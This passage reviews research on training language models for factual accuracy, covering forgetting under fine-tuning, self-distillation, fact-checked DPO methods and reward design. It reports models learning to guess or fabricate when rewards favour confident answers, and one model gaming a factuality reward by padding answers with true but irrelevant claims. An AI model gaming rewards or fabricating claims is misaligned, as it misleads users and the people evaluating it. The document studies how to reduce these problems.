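Most of the lost facts were probably still in the weights. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a model first on only unknown facts and then on a small batch of known ones, a method they call KnownPatch. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate on the test people as one trained entirely on known facts. The final batch contained nothing about the test people, so it could only have improved access to facts the model still stored. Mixing the same known facts evenly through training worked less well.

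Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the forgetting they measured may be a failure of recall. They did not test whether brief training on other facts would bring the forgotten ones back.

### Remedies

Stopping training early and removing unfamiliar examples both reduce false answers, but they also prevent the model from learning new facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took the second approach with Llama 3 by keeping its instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

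Kaplan and colleagues tested remedies for both situations. If the model needs to learn only a format, developers can freeze some of its weights. If it also needs to learn new facts, they recommend self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

L_total = L_SFT + λ KL(teacher ‖ student)

The penalty compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities on the training text. The student is the model in training. The teacher is a copy that was trained for one pass over the known facts and then frozen, so it has learned the format but none of the new facts.

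| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT on feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| SFT on attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting and reduced new learning by about one point. Penalizing changes to the weights prevented much less forgetting, leaving held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. Keeping the student close to the teacher on only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as using the full vocabulary, but using 76 random tokens did not help. Preserving the ranking of plausible answers seems to be the important part.

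Freezing is less reliable than it appears from the table. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of attention matrix.

They also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts started at about 82% and ended at 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so standard SFT had a net loss of about six correct answers and finished 13 behind self-distillation. Standard SFT reduced accuracy here, as it did in the controlled experiments, but ordinary instruction data seems to do much less harm than thousands of deliberately unfamiliar facts.

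### What carries over to preference optimization

The experiments on lost facts all used SFT or similar next-token training. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to DPO, but they did not test this. Since DPO partly trains a model to imitate the chosen answers, unfamiliar chosen answers should carry similar risks. Models lost correct answers in Yamamoto and Kawahara's DPO experiments, and Rozner and colleagues' edits had side effects, which is consistent with this. But neither study compared familiar with unfamiliar chosen answers, so the damage may have other causes.

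RLHF partly avoids the original problem because the model does not imitate outside answers during that stage. Its KL penalty also resembles self-distillation, with the reference model as the teacher, and might protect old facts in a similar way. But RLHF usually starts from a model that has gone through SFT, where it may have learned to guess.

Kang and colleagues' PPO experiments, which provide the evidence that rewards can teach guessing, used answer keys. Human raters make the problem harder because, as Schulman noted, they often lack the information to check a claim. Suppose raters apply the second reward function, which gives 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a false one and 0 for declining, but they accept a false answer as correct with probability f. If a model knows nothing about a question, its expected reward for making up an answer is 2f − 3(1 − f), or 5f − 3. This is higher than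 the reward for declining if raters accept more than 60% of its false answers.

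## Training a model to make fewer false statements

If raters who miss false claims can teach a model to guess, a grader that checks each claim should be able to teach it to stop guessing. Several teams have trained models on preferences from such graders, and the models make fewer false statements, but that alone isn't evidence that they have learned new facts.

Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, six of them true, and after training it leaves out three of the false claims and one of the true ones. Precision, the share of claims that are true, rises from 60% to 83% (five of six). The model needed no new facts to do this, but it must have had some indication of which claims were doubtful, because dropping four at random would have left precision near 60%.

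Leaving claims out is only one way to raise precision. The model could write that Anya was born "in the 1990s" instead of inventing a date, or say that it doesn't know. It could also favour the birthplace it gives in half of its samples over the one it gives in a fifth, which would tend to add true claims as well as remove false ones.

### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built DPO pairs from a language model's own answers. They sampled ten short biographies of each person, used GPT-3.5 to split each biography into separate claims, and scored the biographies in two ways. The first used FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, to measure the share of claims that the person's Wikipedia article supported. The second used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo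 Ma plays, and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The share of answers in the largest matching group was the confidence in that claim, and a biography's score was its average confidence. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores became a training pair.

They trained on prompts about 296 people and tested on prompts about 59 others. They also trained and tested on separate sets of questions about medical conditions. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

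| Training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| DPO, ranked with Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Meta's own chat model, trained with RLHF | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |

In biographies, ranking by confidence removed 60% of the false claims, almost as many as ranking with Wikipedia, so most of that improvement required no outside knowledge. Wikipedia helped more on the medical questions. Ranking with Wikipedia also raised the number of true claims per biography by 40%, while ranking by confidence slightly lowered it. The training pairs contained nothing about the 59 test people, so the extra true claims about them must have come mostly from facts the model had already stored. The Wikipedia scores may have taught it which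 kinds of claim it usually gets right. Human checkers rated the accuracy of Llama-1's biographies at 58% after SFT and 85% after the Wikipedia-ranked training, so the measured improvement was not simply due to fact-checker errors.

A later method shows that even the number of true claims can rise without outside facts. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped sentences with similar meanings. An answer gained a point for each sentence that had at least one match and lost a point for each sentence that had none. The answers with the highest and lowest totals formed a DPO pair. Precision on biographies rose from 55.9% to 58.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 41.7% to 51.8% for Phi-3, a smaller model from Microsoft.

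Llama reached higher precision by making more true claims, and Phi-3 by making fewer false ones. Multiplying average precision by the average number of claims gives a rough count of true claims, and the rest are false. Llama's true claims rose from about 34 to 39 per biography, and its false claims also rose a little, from 27 to 29. Phi-3's true claims fell from about 37 to 35, and its false claims fell from 52 to 32. The scoring probably explains the difference. Because it adds up points, it favours long answers from a model whose samples mostly agree and short answers from a model whose samples don't.

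### When better answers make a worse model

A model with access to documents writes more accurate biographies, which could serve as the preferred answers in training. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME* with Llama-2-7B, training on biographies of 500 people and testing on 183.

| Model or training | True claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, examples in the prompt | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
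| Base model, with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on biographies written without documents | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, the model's own biographies ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred to those without | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

The preferred answers in the last row were much more accurate than the rejected ones, yet training on them raised the number of false claims by about half compared with SFT on similar text. Lin, Gao and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar facts in the preferred answers, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that such answers teach a model to guess. The model learned to write as if it had documents, but it had none at test time. The test does not show whether it also learned some facts about the 500 people in the training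 data.

Ordinary preference training also increased false claims. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on human-written answers, then used DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself had ranked for helpfulness. A judge preferred the new model's answers to the old one's 72.9% of the time. The new model's biographies contained more true claims (24.6, up from 21.1) but also more false ones (35.0, up from 26.8). Its answers to general requests were 64% longer.

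FLAME trains the model differently on requests for facts. For those requests, SFT uses answers sampled from the base model instead of human-written ones, and DPO includes extra pairs of the model's own answers ranked by a fact-checker. The resulting model averaged 25.9 true and 28.5 false claims per biography and was about as helpful as the model trained with ordinary DPO. When the researchers applied only the fact-checked pairs to the original SFT model, true claims fell to 19.8 and false claims to 23.9, so training for accuracy alone had mostly made the model give fewer details.

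### Scoring each sentence

A preferred answer usually contains some false sentences, and a rejected answer usually contains some true ones. Ordinary DPO makes the whole preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, including its mistakes. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, had an automatic checker called ANAH-v2 label every sentence, then left the misleading ones out of the margin:

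m = Σ_C log(q(s)/p(s)) − Σ_D log(q(s)/p(s))

Here C contains only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and D only the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. The probability of each sentence s depends on the prompt and the sentences before it. The rest of the DPO loss is unchanged.

"Mask-DPO" trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The share of sentences that the model ANAH-v2 labelled correct rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO. Correct sentences increased from 461 to 548, and incorrect ones fell from 476 to 161. But the same model had also provided the training labels. By FActScore's count, true claims per answer stayed about the same (5.95 before and 5.90 after), while false claims fell from 21.3 to 18.6.

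On biographies, a task absent from the training data, true claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2 and false claims from 31.6 to 15.2. The trained model's average precision of 39.4% was close to the 40.5% of Meta's 70-billion-parameter instruct model, but the larger model gave nearly twice as many true claims per biography (23.6).

Gu and colleagues also repeated FLAME's experiment with documents. Training the model to prefer answers written with a reference document lowered its precision on the 177 questions to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model. The number of correct sentences nearly doubled, to 877, but the number of incorrect ones almost tripled, to 1,347. Precision fell while the number of true statements rose, which is the reverse of the worked example.

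The Mask-DPO paper argues that its training method changes a model's knowledge, not only its choice of answers. Its experiment sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest share of correct sentences. With one sample, the original model scored 47.8% and the trained model 70.7%. With 256 samples, they scored 81.0% and 94.1%. The paper reasons that if training had only made good answers more frequent, the two models' scores should have converged as the number of samples grew.

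The gap did shrink, though, from 22.9 points to 13.1. On this measure, a one-sentence answer also gets a perfect score if the sentence is correct, so a model that has learned to write brief, cautious answers could stay ahead at any number of samples. The test topics were also absent from training, so it is hard to see how learning new facts could have produced the gap.

Training on some topics can still change answers about others. Gu and colleagues split the training topics by how close they were to the test topics in the model's own representations. Training on the nearer group gave a score of 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the farther group. They suggest that a model confuses neighbouring topics and that training helps it distinguish them, which would improve its use of stored facts. However, *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found that several preference methods did little to improve accuracy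 on questions outside the training domain, mainly because they changed the models too little.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

Rewarding a model only for precision encourages short answers, since one safe claim is easier to get right than fifty. If the reward also counts true claims, the model can learn to pad its answers. In an early experiment reported in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long and accurate account of immigration law.

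They designed a reward with three terms to prevent both problems:

R = s/(n + 1) + λ log(1 + s) + μb

The answer contains n claims, and Google search results support s of them. The value of b is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of reasoning about facts, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 questions. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. "False" means that the search results did not support the claim. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

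| Reward | Precision | True claims | False claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

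GPT-4o gave its lowest rating to the model with the best precision and few false claims, because that model had learned to add true but irrelevant statements. The paper's main model was trained with a reward for precision and relevance, with λ, the weight on detail, set to zero. It still made 23% more true claims than the original model and about half as many false ones. The precision term may discourage very short answers because it has an extra 1 in the denominator. An answer with one true claim and no false ones scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty true claims and no false ones scores 0.98.

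The model therefore made more true claims and fewer false ones, which is a better result than Mask-DPO's on biographies. Some of the increase in true claims may come from reasoning before answering, which helps models recall stored facts. But reasoning alone isn't enough, since DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7% on the same tests, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. The search results brought outside information into the reward, but the model received it only as a score for an entire answer. It is therefore more likely that the model got better at selecting and recalling facts it already knew than that it learned thousands of new ones.

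### Lowering a common wrong answer

All these methods rank answers written by a model, apart from the variants that used documents or another model's text. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead give the model the true answer and apply DPO during continued pretraining. They argue that common facts can keep a model from learning rare ones. If a training corpus mentions the red shoes of one brand a thousand times as often as the blue shoes of another, a model may learn to answer "red" for both. They therefore say training should lower the probability of the common false answer so that the model can learn the true one, a principle they call "debiasing then learning".

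The falsehoods come from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. Each true answer is paired with five of the wrong answers that the model favours for that type of question. The training loss is the DPO loss plus a next-token loss on the question and true answer. The table shows results for the Qwen3-4B base model on PopQA and on a second set of questions made from Wikidata. "Among 50" is the share of questions for which a beam search with 50 candidates included the right answer.

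| Training | PopQA, accuracy | PopQA, among 50 | Wikidata, accuracy | Wikidata, among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 67.0% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 18.1% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| Next-token loss alone | 30.0% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 37.7% | 66.4% | 46.2% | 79.0% |

Using DPO alone to make common falsehoods less likely made the model worse on PopQA, even though the chosen answers were true. Liu, Lv and colleagues note that when the true answer is very unlikely, DPO tends to lower the probability of the false answer instead of raising that of the true one. However, DPO alone improved accuracy on the Wikidata questions. Many of these ask for a colour, material, shape or industry, so they have fewer plausible answers, and stopping the model from always giving its most likely answer helps more.

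The experiments don't establish that a falsehood has to become less likely before a model can learn the truth. Every training step uses both losses, and no experiment varies their order. Next-token training also lowers the false answer's score without DPO. If a model gives a false answer 90% probability and the true one 0.1%, a step on the true answer raises the true answer's score in proportion to 0.999 and lowers the false answer's score in proportion to 0.9. Adding DPO may help because the model keeps learning the common answer from other questions of the same type, and the preference pairs counteract this. DPO also pushes the model further towards the true answer, so a run with a stronger next-token loss would be a useful comparison.

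PretrainRL probably teaches some facts, since it presents each PopQA question and answer three times. However, the researchers appear to have tested the model on the same questions they trained it on, so some of the gain may come from memorized replies. They chose base models because they expected post-trained ones to resist new knowledge, but the instruct version of Qwen3-4B gained almost as much on PopQA (22.5 points) as the base version (24.6).

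They give one example in which the model supposedly remembered an answer it couldn't state. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the original model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th, with a probability of about 10⁻³². But a model could easily build that answer from the name in the question without having learned it.

### Rewards for confident guesses

Preference training can also increase false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward model which favours length and confidence over accuracy will make a language model more likely to produce detailed fabrications. FLAME measured an increase in false claims after training a model for helpfulness, although the model also made more true claims.

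In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument about grading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Pretraining can be expected to produce some errors of this kind. Under their assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. They then ask why post-training doesn't remove these errors.

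Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Using the same scoring as a reward would directly train a model to guess. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question, and seven are "I don't know". If the eighth is a lucky guess, training makes it more likely and the refusals less likely. If the eighth is a wrong guess, the reward has no effect. The reward therefore never makes refusals more likely.

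Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. A threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. The reward with which Kang and colleagues taught a model to decline is the case t = 60%.

Accuracy alone can leave out a lot about a model's performance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, illustrates this with the SimpleQA scores of two of the company's older models.

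| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, however, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The two models may differ in what they know as well as in how often they guess, but o4-mini's extra attempts evidently produced very few right answers.

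Kalai and colleagues' argument shows what a model gains by guessing on a given test, but not how much such tests shape post-training. They assume that developers try to do well on leaderboards, and they repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Experiments such as Kang and colleagues' provide the direct evidence that rewards change guessing.

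### Telling new facts from better selection

A rise in precision (the share of claims that are true) or in the number of true claims doesn't show whether a model learned new facts or got better at choosing which claims to make. In an open-ended answer the model chooses what to write about, so the two sets of claims are about different facts. Researchers need to choose the facts in advance and ask about the same ones both before and after training. They should count right, wrong and declined answers separately, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* recommends, and then repeat the test with an instruction to answer every question.

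If the trained model makes fewer mistakes when it can decline to answer, but gets no more answers right when it must answer every question, training has improved its choice of which questions to answer. If it does get more right, the next step is to sample many answers from the original model. Facts that appear in those samples more often than guessing would explain were probably already stored, and training made them easier to recall.

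Researchers can show that a model has learned a new fact only if the training text or the grader supplied that fact. They also need the same controls as with invented people: answers that are hard to guess, new wordings, and a copy of the model trained without the fact. The tests by Tian, Gu and their colleagues cannot meet this standard because they used people and topics absent from the training data. PretrainRL did test facts that it had supplied. Holding some of those facts out of training and rewording the questions would show how much its models had learned beyond the replies themselves.
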